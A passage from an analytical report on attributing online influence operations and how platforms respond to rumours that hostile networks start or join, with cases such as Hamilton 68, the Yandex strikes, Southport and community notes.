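The scale is useful because investigators can apply it quickly, without measuring what anybody believed. Most operations score low on it. DiResta gives the example of six networks, three linked to China and three to Iran, that Twitter caught targeting the American midterm elections of 2022. They produced 705,864 tweets, of which 592,333 (84 per cent) received no likes. She and her colleagues used to insist that evidence of effort is not evidence of impact. The four operations against the French elections also failed to spread beyond their own accounts and sites, according to Dhiver, which would put them in Nimmo's lowest two categories.

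The scale measures how far a story got, not what spread it. Suppose thirty fake accounts post the dam rumour and nobody reads them, but thousands of residents are also repeating it, and the mayor orders an evacuation because of the residents. The story has reached category six. An investigator who scored the fake accounts by the story's reach would attribute the residents' effect to them.

### How companies state what they know

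Most public attributions come from companies, and each company words them differently. Meta's threat reports usually list the number of accounts removed, their followers, and the amount and currency of their advertising spending. Meta words its attributions with some care. In 2022 it said it had found links between one network and "individuals associated with the US military", and in 2023 it used the same formula for Chinese law enforcement. With this wording, Meta links a network to individuals without making a claim about who gave them orders.

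Google's quarterly bulletins are much shorter. A typical entry gives the number of YouTube channels closed, the country the operation was "linked to", and a sentence or two about the content. It gives almost no grounds for the link.

OpenAI has different evidence, because it can read what operators ask its models to do. In June 2025 it reported on a network, probably Chinese, whose operators had used ChatGPT to write what looked like an internal performance review of their work. The accounts' behaviour on social media matched the steps in the review, which is much better evidence of organisation and purpose than any similarity score. OpenAI sees less of what happens after posting, and has used Nimmo's scale to estimate the impact. None of the five operations in its first report on influence operations, in May 2024, scored above two.

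Intelligence agencies often state how confident they are in a judgment, so that readers know how far to rely on it. The companies mostly convey their confidence through small choices of wording, which journalists tend to leave out.

In August 2026, X announced that it had found a bot farm of about 200,000 accounts, of which 200 were posting about American AI and energy policy, including electricity prices and the cost of data centres. DiResta calls it X's first public takedown in years. X said its inquiry was into "suspected Chinese inauthentic accounts", and that the 200 were posting in a way that "could manipulate a legitimate debate". But the word "suspected" is missing from the headlines *X reveals foreign adversary behind fake accounts disseminating anti-data center messaging* (Nitzberg, 2026) and *X says China used hundreds of bot accounts to amplify fears* (TechSpot, 2026).

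X's announcement supports a narrower conclusion. The 200 accounts were one in a thousand of those it found, and the purpose of the other 199,800 is a separate matter. A network that operates from China may belong to the state, a contractor or a spammer. The 200 accounts also don't show that opposition to data centres comes from China, since many Americans already shared the fears in question, as TechSpot's headline noted.

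Twitter used to give outsiders a way to test such claims. DiResta writes that platforms often released takedown data to independent researchers before critics recast this work as censorship. The researchers sometimes confirmed the platform's account of who was responsible and sometimes did not.

### Eleven coordinated groups in a war

Coordination reveals little about who is behind it, as shown by the 11 groups, 541 accounts in all, that Elmas and colleagues found in posts about the war between Israel and Hamas. Anyone could see whom at least four of the groups supported. One pasted an identical sentence urging American lawmakers to press for de-escalation, taken from an open campaign that the Friends Committee on National Legislation, the Quakers' lobbying organisation, had published on its website. Another asked for Starlink internet access for Gaza during a real communications blackout.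 A third reposted the press office and magazines of the Ahmadiyya Muslim community, and a fourth mainly circulated Islamic greetings from a Pakistani religious organisation.

Even so, apart from one tweet in Chinese, the accounts in the Quaker case had posted nothing original except the campaign's text, and they reposted heavily. Elmas's team suspects that someone may have used a network of bots. If so, the accounts were fake but the campaign was genuine, and a moderator could remove the accounts without concluding that the Quakers had hired them, since anyone can copy a lobby group's slogan.

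The three groups that spread misleading claims were also unlike one another:

- The largest group mostly reposted accounts associated with Ali Khamenei, Iran's Supreme Leader when the war began. Six of its posts concerned the explosion at Gaza's Al-Ahli hospital, and either blamed Israel directly or treated deleted Israeli posts as proof of guilt. Responsibility for the explosion is still in dispute.
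- An Indonesian group reposted a false report that Shani Louk, a German-Israeli woman whom Hamas had abducted, was alive in a Gaza hospital. The group supplied 44 of the post's 691 reposts.
- A group of eight accounts promoted an Indian fact-checking organisation. Five of its posts accused Al Jazeera of staging scenes with dead bodies, using footage that actually came from a student protest in Egypt in 2013. It also shared legitimate corrections.

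Although the first group is the obvious candidate for a state operation and plainly benefited Iran's leadership, Elmas and colleagues say they would need more evidence to call it state-sponsored, since sincere admirers also repost a leader. They place the 11 groups on a continuum from open organising to patterns suggestive of deception, and say they cannot tell from their data where a given group belongs.

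Tone did not help identify the false claims either. The group with the most hostile language, which promoted the Islamist movement Hizb ut-Tahrir, had no misleading posts among those checked. The fact-checking group was less hostile in tone than ordinary users.

The figure of three groups is probably too low. A language model, GPT-5.2, flagged 12 of the 191 posts as misleading, and one researcher verified those 12 but not the other 179. The check also covered only posts that at least five accounts in a group had reposted, so it missed a fourth group that pasted the hospital claim by hand. The misleading posts do seem to be concentrated in a few groups, since 12 posts scattered at random would fall within three groups or fewer only 3.9 per cent of the time.

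Elmas's team also simulated removing accounts. Removing the nine that had most often reposted the known misleading posts eliminated 18.6 per cent of the misleading reposts and left five of the 12 posts with no coordinated support. When the team instead removed the busiest accounts overall, even 30 of them, every misleading post kept some coordinated support, because those accounts mostly reposted advocacy. A platform that targeted the most active coordinated accounts would mainly remove campaigners.

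### Hamilton 68

The best-known failure of attribution began with a list of accounts that outsiders could not check. In August 2017 the Alliance for Securing Democracy, a project of the German Marshall Fund, launched a website called Hamilton 68. It displayed the hashtags and links shared most by about 600 Twitter accounts that its makers had tied to Russian influence. Journalists quoted it often. In January 2018, when Republicans were demanding the release of a memo about FBI surveillance, the hashtag #ReleaseTheMemo rose on the site, and senior Democrats asked Twitter and Facebook to investigate Russian involvement.

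Yoel Roth, then a senior member of Twitter's safety team, reconstructed the list from the dashboard's requests to Twitter's servers. According to internal emails that the journalist Matt Taibbi published in January 2023, the list had 644 accounts, of which 36 had registered in Russia. Roth complained in the emails that the dashboard was labelling legitimate right-leaning users as Russian bots, but Twitter did not say so publicly at the time.

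The makers replied that they had never claimed every account was Russian or automated. They said the list combined accounts that Russia controlled with those of real people who amplified Russian themes, knowingly or not, and that journalists had ignored their repeated clarifications. This defence has some merit. Clint Watts, one of the makers, had told BuzzFeed as early as February 2018 that he was unconvinced by the talk of bots. Registration data also understate Russian control, because the Internet Research Agency's staff disguised their location.

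The defence is more convincing about the makers' honesty than about the tool's reliability. If the list contained ordinary Americans who agreed with some Russian positions, a hashtag might have risen on the dashboard only because those Americans were discussing it that day. Nobody could tell how much of the rise came from Moscow, and the makers kept the list secret, partly so that operators could not adapt. A successor that the Alliance launched in 2019 avoids this guesswork by following diplomats and state media, whose affiliation is public.

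### The bots that did not fall silent

Between October 7 and 11, 2026, Ukrainian drones struck three data centres belonging to Yandex, Russia's largest search company. Within days many people were saying that social media was calmer because the strikes had knocked out Russia's bots. Ukraine's president, Volodymyr Zelensky, repeated the claim. Lithuania's prime minister called for more such strikes to protect elections (Vivdych, 2026, *Ukrainian drones hit three of Russian tech giant Yandex's data centers*).

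The evidence was a genuine chart from Cloudflare, which handles traffic for millions of websites. It showed automated traffic from Yandex's network falling to 0.4 per cent of its recent peak. Graphika's *Yandex Strikes, Russian Bots and Influence Operations* explains that this traffic comes mostly from Yandex's crawler, a program that reads web pages for the search engine. The story depended on confusing crawlers with fake accounts, which are also called "bots". Someone then put the logo of the British party Reform UK beside the chart, which contained no data about the party, and that version drew 674,000 views.

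Graphika tested the claims against its own maps of political communities. On Sunday, October 11, accounts in communities around the German far-right party AfD published 40,365 posts, 4 per cent fewer than the 42,040 a week earlier. Over the previous 11 weeks, the Sunday total had risen or fallen by as much as 38 per cent. The number of active accounts fell from 1,037 to 1,022. None of the communities named in the claims lost its heaviest posters.

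A rival graphic showed activity around the AfD dropping by 56 per cent. If that figure had been right and the strikes had caused the drop, more than half of the activity would have come from Russia, and many of the party's apparent supporters would not have existed. Facciani (2026) reports in *The Russian Bots Didn't Disappear. So Why Did the Internet Feel Nicer?* that the Polish political scientist Jarosław Wolski, who had shared the graphic with millions, deleted it and apologised after learning that it was AI-generated.

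Graphika's check rules out a collapse, but with swings of 38 per cent it could have missed a modest loss of Russian accounts. Holnburger (2026), in *Sand im Getriebe der Desinfomaschine?*, written for the German research institute CeMAS, also called the viral graphics misleading but allowed that the strikes might have had consequences. A month later Vivdych (2026), in *Did drone strikes on Yandex slow Russian bots?*, reported a study by the Ukrainian group CAT-UA, which found that pro-Kremlin messaging fell on three of five topics on October 8 and 11. This is suggestive at most, because an outage in Russia silences ordinary Russians as well as paid ones, and Graphika had itself seen declines in Russian-speaking spaces.

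The belief that Russian bots had gone silent was itself an organic rumour about a hostile campaign. DiResta (2026), in *The Russian Bots Went Silent. Or Did They?*, notes that much of the apparent corroboration came from how social media felt to people. Facciani relays one explanation, which is that people posted happily about their calmer feeds, the recommendation software gave them more of what they were engaging with, and the feeds really did improve. He concedes that nobody can fully rule out the rumour, because platforms have cut off so much of researchers' access to data.

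### Location labels on X

In November 2025 X began displaying the country in which each account was based. Users soon found that several popular accounts claiming to be American patriots were apparently posting from other continents, so the labels exposed some deception. They also showed the wrong country for some users. X warned in a notice that travel or a virtual private network could affect the result, and its head of product, Nikita Bier, acknowledged "rough edges". The company soon withdrew a related label showing where an account had been created, because the data for old accounts were unreliable.

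X's location label showed Motasem Dalloul, a journalist in Gaza, as being in Poland. Israel's foreign ministry publicised this as evidence that his reporting was fake, and he answered with a video of himself among the ruins. X did not explain his label in detail. Many people in Gaza were getting online with foreign eSIMs. These digital SIM cards can route traffic through another country, which would be enough to produce such an error.

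If the location label were wrong for one account in 200, about 5,000 of the million people posting on the night of the storm would appear to be somewhere else, ten times the number of operators in the earlier example. A correct label can also mislead, because an emigrant who is abroad may have parents in the valley. Viginum's finding on Rokh Solis relied partly on the location of accounts in Israel, which would have been weak evidence on its own.

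### Leaving the question open in Canada

Sometimes there is too little evidence to decide whether a hostile actor is behind a rumour. During Canada's 2021 election campaign, false claims about the Conservative Party circulated on WeChat, a Chinese messaging app that many Chinese Canadians use for news. Several were about Kenny Chiu, a Conservative member of parliament near Vancouver who had proposed a public register of people working for foreign governments. Posts described the register as a threat to the whole Chinese community.

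In September 2021, a monitoring unit at Canada's foreign ministry reported that the WeChat posts might be an information operation by the Chinese Communist Party. The public inquiry into foreign interference, led by Judge Marie-Josée Hogue, later examined what officials had known. They had seen signs of coordination, and the claims suited Beijing. But Chinese Canadians also had sincere objections to a hawkish party and worries about a bill, and news accounts on WeChat routinely copy one another. The officials could not establish whether the Chinese state had directed the posts, and the inquiry did not settle the question.

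A panel of five senior civil servants could warn the public, but only if an incident threatened Canada's ability to hold a free and fair election. The panel judged that this threshold had not been met and made no announcement. The decision not to accuse China was sound given the evidence, because a mistaken accusation would have dismissed Canadian voters' own opinions as foreign propaganda.

Officials can publish a judgment and say that it is uncertain. In August 2023 the foreign ministry announced that a network of WeChat accounts had spread false stories about another Conservative, Michael Chong, that May. It had found that a third of the network was known state media or accounts with probable but opaque links to the Chinese state. The rest were anonymous accounts that had not previously covered Canadian politics. The ministry called China's role "highly probable" and said that unequivocal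 proof was impossible.

Anyone could have checked the claims about Chiu's bill against its text without knowing who was behind them. Officials issued no public correction during the campaign, and Chiu lost his seat. Hogue found a reasonable possibility that the false claims had affected the result in his district, but could not say that they had.

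## Real rumours that a hostile network joins

The false claims about Kenny Chiu's bill could have come from the Chinese state, from voters who disliked the bill, or from both. The last possibility is difficult for moderators, because thousands of sincere people may be sharing a story that a few dozen fake accounts are also pushing.

### Who starts and who joins

Operators and the public can end up spreading the same claim in three ways:

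- An operation starts the claim and the public adopts it. In a report on Storm-1516, a series of 77 Russian operations since late 2023, Viginum describes how this works. The operators publish a story, pass it through other media outlets so that it seems to have an independent source, and then amplify it.
- The public starts the claim and an operation amplifies it. The operators need not invent anything, and the story already has an audience.
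- Both run side by side. A storm or a shooting prompts residents and operators to post similar things at about the same time, without either copying the other.

Whether a hostile network started a rumour or joined it matters most in the early hours. Removing the network's accounts may stop a claim it has just planted, but if it joined a rumour that was already spreading, the real people spreading it will still be there. The difference matters less once people have adopted a planted claim, because they are as sincere as people who thought of it themselves.

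Analysts usually look first for the earliest post. This is useful but unreliable, because the earliest post they can find may not be the first. People delete posts, and rumours often begin in private messages or on another platform.

Repost records are the best evidence of whether the fake accounts influenced the public or the reverse, because they show who took the claim from whom. They miss people who copy the text or share a screenshot. In those cases, analysts can run a Granger causality test, which checks whether the fake accounts' activity in one ten-minute period helps predict how much the public posts in the next, beyond what the public's own earlier posts predict. If the public's activity helps predict the fake accounts' activity but not the reverse, the operators were following the public. But operators who watch the news closely may post a few minutes before everyone else and seem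 to lead people who would have posted anyway.

The operators' share of the total is even harder to establish. Suppose people in the flooded valley share the dam rumour 10,000 times. Thirty fake accounts make 300 of those shares, and another 1,500 come from residents whose repost chains lead back to a fake account. The operators' share is 3 per cent, or 18 per cent if those residents' reposts are included. If 1,000 of the 1,500 residents would have heard the rumour from a neighbour and shared it anyway, the operators added 800 shares, or 8 per cent. There is no record of what those residents would otherwise have heard, so the estimate should be a range. The figure could even be above 18 per cent if the fake accounts' activity led the platform's software to recommend the story more widely.

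### Sincere people inside an operation

Influence operations often depend on people who do not know they are helping. In *Disinformation as Collaborative Work* (2019), Starbird, Arif and Wilson describe these operations as joint work between organised agents and online crowds. They take the term "unwitting agents" from Ladislav Bittman, a former disinformation officer who defected to the United States in 1968, though they find it problematic. They compare three cases, which they call orchestrated, cultivated and emergent.

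The Internet Research Agency's work on American politics is the orchestrated case. The agency ran more than 3,000 Twitter accounts, about half of them in English. Roughly 300 posed as either Black Lives Matter activists or white conservatives. These accounts wrote about a third of the agency's English tweets and received 85 per cent of the retweets, 18.5 million in all. The agency did not create the movements it imitated, and its first tweets about Black Lives Matter appeared about 18 months after the movement began.

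The researchers had been studying arguments about Black Lives Matter, and published a paper on them in November 2017. Shortly afterwards, a congressional committee released a list of the agency's accounts, and the researchers recognised several from their study, including some featured in the paper. They had read these conversations closely without noticing that some of the activists were agency employees in St Petersburg, so a moderator with five minutes is unlikely to notice.

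The cultivated case concerns the White Helmets, volunteers who rescued people after air strikes in Syria's civil war. On Twitter, accounts hostile to them outnumbered supportive ones by about 40 per cent and produced about three times as much content. Most of the hostile accounts seemed to belong to sincere activists, many of whom came from anti-war or pro-Palestinian causes. Russian state outlets interviewed and promoted the journalists these activists followed. The researchers found little evidence that anyone directed the activists, although this could have happened in private messages.

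In the emergent case, a community of conspiracy theorists claimed, on its own initiative, that one mass shooting after another was staged. Russian and Iranian state media, among many other websites, then supplied articles that kept the theories going.

Starbird and colleagues conclude that a policy against coordinated inauthentic behaviour works poorly once a campaign has taken root, because by then most of the people spreading it are authentic. Operators also borrow from these people, which makes the two groups harder to tell apart.

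### The Resisters event

On July 31, 2018, Facebook removed eight pages, 17 profiles and seven Instagram accounts that worked together under false identities. *Removing Bad Actors on Facebook* (Gleicher, 2018) explains that a page called Resisters helped expose the others. An account that Facebook had already attributed to the Internet Research Agency had shared one of Resisters' events, and an agency account had been one of the page's administrators for seven minutes.

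Resisters had also created an event listing for a protest in Washington on August 10 to 12, against a second "Unite the Right" rally by the white nationalists who had gathered in Charlottesville a year before. Its administrators invited five legitimate pages to co-host the event, which posted details of transport, materials and meeting places. About 2,600 users had marked themselves interested and more than 600 had said they would attend. Facebook disabled the listing, contacted the co-hosts and began telling the users what had happened.

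The organisers objected that the protest was theirs. Dylan Petrohilos, whose group was one of the co-hosts, pointed out that they had permits and that dozens of local groups were taking part, DCist reported. He told The Outline that Resisters might have created the listing but that it was "also a legitimate Facebook event". The coalition had formed after the rally's organiser announced his plans. The fake page had started the listing, but real activists had their own reason to protest, and each side used the other's work.

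According to HuffPost, the organisers said hundreds of hours of work had gone into the event. One organiser told the press that the announcement might also reduce participation because people were "trying to find out what's legit and what's not" (Manila Bulletin, *Facebook page's removal angers Washington protest organizers*, 2018). The digital rights group EFF complained that Facebook had given the activists no chance to explain their part or dispute the alleged Russian connection.

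Facebook had not named Russia as the culprit. Its chief security officer, Alex Stamos, wrote in the same announcement that the links to the agency were not enough to do so, because genuine political groups had also interacted with its content and someone else might be copying its methods. Readers who heard of a link to the agency could easily miss this.

Facebook had reason to act quickly, because an unknown party controlled the listing for a tense demonstration ten days away and could have sent people to the wrong place. That justified taking control away from Resisters at once, but Facebook could have left the listing with the five real co-hosts.

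The announcement shows that Facebook already handled some of its other products this way. Gleicher mentions a group of about 4,000 members, created by Russian government actors, that had stayed online after Facebook disabled its administrators the year before. He explains that groups normally stay up when they lose their administrators. Facebook then removed the group to protect its members' privacy before a research organisation published a report on it. It is unclear whether the event software would have allowed a similar handover.

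Facebook's 2019 rules would not have helped. Facebook had left the co-hosts' pages up in 2018, but a strict reader of the rules could have counted the co-hosts among the authentic accounts "directly involved" in a campaign.

### Bedbugs in Paris

The 2023 bedbug alarm in France began with the public. Sightings in homes and hotels had multiplied over the summer, then people posted footage of insects in high-speed trains and the Paris metro, and French and foreign media picked it up. On October 3, *France declares war on bedbugs* (Quilty-Harper and Torsoli, 2023) described the "rash of bedbug sightings" with no suggestion of foreign involvement. The government called an emergency meeting, and a member of parliament brought a test tube of bedbugs into the chamber.

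Later that month, RMC radio cited intelligence agents who strongly suspected Russia of feeding the fear. *Russia spread bedbug panic in France, intelligence services suspect* reports that they suspected it of using fake articles made to look as if they came from respected French newspapers.

On March 1, 2024, the minister for European affairs, Jean-Noël Barrot, told the broadcaster TF1 that accounts linked to the Kremlin had "very largely amplified" the issue and had invented a connection between bedbugs and Ukrainian refugees. Swissinfo's *Russian 'disinformation' hyped Paris bedbug scare, French minister says* reports that he stopped short of saying Russia had orchestrated the scare. Some headlines were less precise, including The Moscow Times' *France Blames Bedbug Panic on Russian Disinfo* (2024).

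Barrot's order of events fits the record, but his estimate of scale cannot be checked. "Very largely" could mean that the Russian accounts wrote most of the posts, that they produced most of the views, or only that they posted a great deal. The government does not seem to have published a count of accounts, posts or views. French television and newspapers were covering the bedbugs daily, so the accounts would have needed an enormous audience to supply most of the attention. In the case of the refugee story, however, the minister said the accounts had invented it as well as spread it.

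In the same month as the bedbug alarm, somebody painted Stars of David on buildings in and around Paris. Fortune (2024) reports that more than 1,000 bots linked to Russia relayed photographs of them, and that a French intelligence report said the FSB, Russia's security service, had ordered the graffiti. Russia denies running such campaigns. If the intelligence report is right, a Russian operation started this story but only joined the bedbug one. The photographs were real in both cases, though, and a Parisian who reposted the stars in alarm at antisemitism did not deserve a suspension.

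### The false name after Southport

On July 29, 2024, a 17-year-old murdered three girls at a dance class in Southport, in north-west England. Within hours, a false rumour was circulating that he was Ali Al-Shakati, an asylum seeker who had come by boat the year before and was on a watch list of MI6, the foreign intelligence service. Full Fact's *Incorrect name for Southport stabbings suspect circulates online* reports that Merseyside Police said the name was wrong and that the suspect was from a village in Lancashire and was born in Cardiff. Riots began in Southport the next day and spread to other towns over the following week.

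Accounts of the origin differ. GNET, a research network on extremism and technology, traces the speculation to Channel3Now, a website that presented itself as an American-style television channel. ABC News' *Online misinformation is fueling tensions over the Southport stabbing attack* describes it only as one of the first outlets to report the name. A British newspaper report found earlier versions on social media accounts in Britain, and said foreign agitators and far-right leaders then took them up. The earliest surviving post does not prove that its writer invented the claim, so accusing any one person requires more evidence.

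The search for foreign involvement went wrong at first. On August 1, GB News reported that Channel3Now had links to Russia (Bunn, 2024, *Russian-linked fake news website fuelled lies about Southport stabbings suspect*). Later that month, police in Lahore arrested a Pakistani web developer alleged to have worked for the site. He apparently said that he had taken the false details from another aggregator, according to *Channel3Now Website Controller Arrest* (Bartholomew's Notes, 2024), which compares press reports. The authorities later dropped the case. A site in Lahore could in principle have a Russian client, but this one relied on sensational crime stories and so had a commercial reason to publish the name.

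Most likely, the claim began among British users, a foreign website that hid its location made it look like news, and prominent accounts spread it to millions. Logically Facts (2024) similarly concluded that the site exploited existing anti-immigrant feeling. GNET found that one post by a user with more than 400,000 followers had 6.8 million views by August 8, and that the same user's follow-up, which repeated the false name, had 1.4 million. The Institute for Strategic Dialogue's *From rumours to riots* cites a post by an anti-Muslim account that reached 1.4 million views in two days. View counts include repeat views, and nobody has published the website's share of the total, but accounts with large followings could spread the claim without it.

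Platforms' own software also contributed. TikTok's search box kept suggesting phrases such as "Ali al-Shakati arrested in Southport" long after the police had refuted the name, according to Full Fact's *What the UK riots taught us about social media failure*.

Parliament's inquiries paid more attention to conditions at home than to foreign agents. The Home Affairs Committee examined why the public had known so little in *Police response to the 2024 summer disorder* (2025), and said that limits on what police may disclose had "created an information vacuum" (quoted in The Independent, 2025). Osman reports in *CPS silence fuelled false claims Southport killer was Muslim, rules parliamentary committee* that the committee also criticised prosecutors, whose inconsistent advice had stopped Merseyside Police from releasing facts including the suspect's religion. The committee's explanation is close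 to Shibutani's account of rumour. The Science, Innovation and Technology Committee, which also investigated, called Britain's Online Safety Act "already out of date" in July 2025. In May 2026, MPs were still pressing for reform and the government was resisting, according to Lewis Silkin's *Online safety, generative AI and misinformation* (2026).

### Acting on the operators and sparing the participants

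To stop an operation, the platform can remove the accounts that deceive people about who runs them and leave the rest alone. In the valley, suspending all 6,000 accounts to catch the 30 fakes among them would punish 199 ordinary people for each fake account.

When a hostile network joins a real rumour, the platform has to tell operators from participants, which it cannot do by comparing messages. Antonakaki and Ioannidis found that their detector wrongly flagged some channels that had merely come to believe a campaign. Login and ownership records, which support attribution, work better. Behaviour over time can also help. Elmas and colleagues cite a network of more than 25 accounts, many supposedly in India, that spread copied falsehoods in the first eleven days of the war between Israel and Hamas and kept switching sides, which a sincere supporter of either side would be unlikely to do.

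The main objection to leaving participants alone is that it helps the operation succeed. Operators want real people to spread their material, and by the time a platform removes the fake accounts, real people may be doing all the spreading. The Internet Research Agency drew 18.5 million retweets with a few hundred accounts. If platforms never acted on participants' posts, operators would only need to get real people to take up a story before the fake accounts were removed. Starbird and colleagues suggest that platforms might judge a whole campaign by its strategic purpose and act on content that comes from it, whoever shares it. They concede that this would mean removing posts by sincere activists, including members of oppressed groups who rely on the platforms to organise.

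The weight of this objection depends on whether the story would survive without the operators, and often it would not. The coordinated groups that Elmas and colleagues studied mostly amplified accounts that drew little engagement from anyone outside the groups. Elmas and colleagues also cite a study of 19.5 million Facebook posts about Russia's invasion of Ukraine, in which 15 accounts made 60 to 80 per cent of the propaganda reshares. In such cases, removing a few accounts can greatly reduce a story's spread. It would have done little to the campaign against the White Helmets, because sincere activists were sustaining it.

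The objection fails in the Resisters case because the participants' own message was an ordinary call to protest. Facebook never established what the operators wanted. If they hoped to make Americans distrust one another's movements, deleting the listing may have helped them more than leaving it up, since deletion made a real protest look like a foreign one. Facebook did better by telling the 2,600 users that the operators had created the listing, because the users could then decide for themselves whether to go.

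In the bedbug alarm, the hostile material is easier to separate from the organic rumour. A platform could remove the forged newspaper articles and correct the story about refugees without acting against people's videos of insects on trains.

Southport is the hardest case for sparing participants. Even if someone had taken Channel3Now offline at once, the false name would have stayed up in other people's posts while a crowd gathered near the town's mosque. A platform had good reason to correct the claim wherever it appeared, stop recommending it and remove posts that used it to call for violence, because it put Muslims and asylum seekers in danger. That danger would have been the same if no foreign website had ever published the name. Patrick Hurley, the local MP, said that some of those who came to cause trouble believed what they had read, while others might be the bad-faith actors who wrote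 it. A rule based on harm can deal with the posts of both groups without accusing the believers of working for anyone.

Starbird and colleagues found that a few prominent accounts in the campaign against the White Helmets appeared to be agents of foreign governments or armed groups, but the researchers could barely distinguish these accounts from the activists around them. A platform that removes only the accounts it can show to be deceptive will therefore miss some of those agents. The argument for accepting this is that a wider sweep would mostly remove activists.

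## Choosing the response and what a wrong one costs

On the first night of a rumour, a platform rarely has the records it needs to tell campaign operators from residents. It still has to choose a response, even if that response is to wait. The choice depends on how soon a measure takes effect, whether the platform can undo it, and how it affects people if the rumour turns out to be organic or true.

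The table lists the possible responses to the rumour about the dam and the harm each could do if it is the wrong choice. Researchers have measured only some of these harms, so many of the entries are judgements.

| Response | Speed | Can the platform undo it? | Harm if residents are sincere | Harm if the dam is failing |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Waiting | Immediate | Yes, it can act later | The false claim frightens more people | None |
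| Official correction | As fast as someone can inspect the dam | Only partly, as many people miss a retraction | Almost none | Severe, as people stay at home |
| "Unconfirmed" label | Minutes | Yes | Slight | Some people delay leaving |
| User-written note | Often more than half a day | Yes | Slight | Severe if the note calls the claim false |
| Slower sharing | Minutes | Yes, but not the lost time | Everyone's news travels slowly | The warning arrives late |
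| Reduced reach | Minutes | Yes, but not the lost readers | Authors lose readers without knowing it | The warning reaches fewer people |
| Removal | Seconds | The post can return, usually too late | Authors lose the post and may get a penalty | The warning disappears |
| Account ban | Seconds | Yes, often after days | People lose contacts, pages and income | Witnesses can't post later warnings |
| Network takedown | Weeks or months | Slowly, account by account | Many people lose accounts at once | A community loses its local sources |
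| Public accusation | Minutes to make, months to support | Hardly | Suspicion falls on people it doesn't name | The public dismisses a true warning |

The rows run roughly from least to most restrictive, but the last column doesn't follow that order. An official correction restricts nobody's speech and is usually the best answer to a false rumour. But if the official is wrong, it is among the most dangerous responses, because families who would have left will stay home. An operator that has not yet inspected its dam should say so, and say when it expects to know.

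### Waiting for other users to object

If a platform does nothing, other users will usually answer the claim. On X, volunteers write corrections called "community notes", which appear under a post once enough other volunteers have rated them helpful. *Fact-Checking Comments Precede Community Notes to Misleading Posts on X* (2025) found that more than 99 per cent of the posts that received a note had a fact-checking comment before anyone wrote the first note.

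The presence of a fact-checking comment is a poor guide to whether a post is wrong. In a comparison group of 100 posts that never attracted a note, 79 per cent had such a comment within two hours. The number of these comments is more informative. By the time a first note would typically appear, the median post with a displayed note had 15.5 of them, and the median post in the comparison group had four. But in the flooded valley, one reply will say that the dam is standing and another that it has gone, and people who see only a screenshot will read neither.

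### Notes that arrive the next afternoon

Notes reduce sharing once they appear. *From Birdwatch to Community Notes, from Twitter to X* (2025), a review of the programme's first four years, cites research in which posts with a displayed note drew nearly 50 per cent fewer reposts and over 30 per cent fewer replies and quotes. *Community notes reduce engagement with and diffusion of false information online* (2025) compared each post that received a note with a weighted mix of similar posts that did not. Reductions were largest when the note appeared soon after the post or when the post was already drawing a lot of attention.

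Few volunteer-written notes appear soon after a post. *Beyond the Crowd* (2025) examined about 30,000 notes on health-related posts and found that 87.9 per cent never collected enough votes for a verdict, so readers never saw them. The median wait for a first note was 10.4 hours, and voting took another 7.2. At that pace, a note on a clip posted at 11 p.m. would appear at about half past four the next afternoon. On Telegram, half of all forwards came within about two hours of the original post. A dramatic clip from a flood would probably get volunteers' attention sooner than a typical health post. Language models can also draft notes quickly, but that shortens only the wait for a first note, not the voting.

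A note may not be the best correction for a frightening claim. The review of the programme describes a study by Kankham and Hou that distinguished "wish" rumours, which people would like to be true, from "dread" rumours, which scare them. Notes worked particularly well against wish rumours, but showing related news articles worked better against dread rumours. A claim that a dam has burst is a dread rumour, so a link to the operator's page or a local newspaper may do more than a volunteer's note.

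Notes don't seem to change how their targets behave afterwards. *Community-based fact-checking does not detectably reduce subsequent misleading posting by corrected users* (2026) compared people on X whose posts received displayed notes between October 2022 and June 2024 with people whose posts had only proposed notes that X never showed. The corrected users did not detectably cut back on misleading posts. This matters if the aim is to deter operators, who will not be embarrassed by a note, but much less for a resident who was wrong once about a dam and doesn't habitually post misleading material.

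### Slowing a story without telling anyone

Platforms can also slow down a whole type of sharing without judging what is true. Meta did this in May 2021, when protests over the eviction of Palestinian families in East Jerusalem grew into fighting between Israel and Hamas. To lower the risk of violence offline, it reduced the visibility of all content in Israel and Palestine that users had repeatedly reshared. BSR, a consultancy Meta commissioned to review its conduct in the crisis, describes the measure in its 2022 report.

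Restricting resharing treats all opinions alike but puts speakers with few followers at a disadvantage. An official with half a million followers can reach people without reshares, while a stranger's warning about a road or a river can spread only through them.

Many users noticed fewer people seeing their posts. BSR found three possible reasons: the measure against reshared posts, penalties on individual accounts, and two Instagram faults on May 5 and 6 that affected stories worldwide. Users could not tell which applied to them. Meta notified people when it made their accounts harder to find in searches, but not when it moved their posts lower in other people's feeds. Someone who suspects a penalty but has received no notice has nothing to appeal. A platform can reverse a demotion in seconds, but it has little reason to if nobody knows to ask. In December 2023 Meta told Human Rights Watch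 that users outside the European Union could not appeal demotions at all.

### The New York Post story

Facebook and Twitter responded differently to the same story before the 2020 American presidential election. On October 14, about three weeks before the vote, the New York Post reported that Hunter Biden, son of the Democratic candidate, was involved with the Ukrainian gas company Burisma. According to the Los Angeles Times' *Facebook, Twitter try to contain Hunter Biden report amid disinformation crackdown* (2020), Facebook said within hours that it would show the story to fewer people until outside fact-checkers had verified it. Soon afterwards, Twitter stopped users from sharing the link at all, citing its rule on hacked materials. The companies had never before used these policies against a major news outlet.

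Facebook's part in the case shows how an expected attribution can shape a response, although the story was a signed newspaper article rather than an organic rumour. In a letter to a congressional committee, Meta (2024) said that the FBI had warned it before the election about a potential Russian disinformation operation concerning the Biden family and Burisma. When a story on that subject appeared, Facebook demoted it and sent it to fact-checkers. The story matched the warning only in its subject, and subjects that interest Russian operators in an election year also interest newspapers. Mark Zuckerberg, the company's chief executive, wrote in the letter that the reporting had turned out not to be Russian disinformation and that "we shouldn't have demoted the story".

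Neither measure stopped the story from spreading. It drew 2.59 million likes, comments and shares in a week, more than double the total for the next biggest story about Trump or Biden, according to Axios' *NY Post story goes massive on social media despite crackdowns* (2020). Facebook, which had only reduced the story's reach, accounted for 83 per cent of these interactions. On Twitter, shares rose from about 5,500 every 15 minutes to about 10,000 after the block, according to the analytics firm Zignal Labs (Mediaite's *Twitter Crackdown on Hunter Biden Story Caused Massive Spike in Interest*).

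The block may have doubled the story's audience, as many people concluded, but the figures don't prove it. The story was only hours old and would probably have grown anyway, and Zignal could not measure how much it would have grown without the block. But the companies' action did become news in its own right. Five of the week's ten biggest stories were about the article, its fallout or the platforms' reaction.

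Twitter's chief executive, Jack Dorsey, said two days later that "straight blocking of URLs was wrong" (Fortune (2020)). Users could share the reporting again, but the newspaper was still locked out of its account. Facebook made a broader change and no longer demotes stories in the United States while it waits for fact-checkers. This prevents a repeat of the error, but it also removes one of the few measures that a platform can use before the facts are clear and reverse afterwards.

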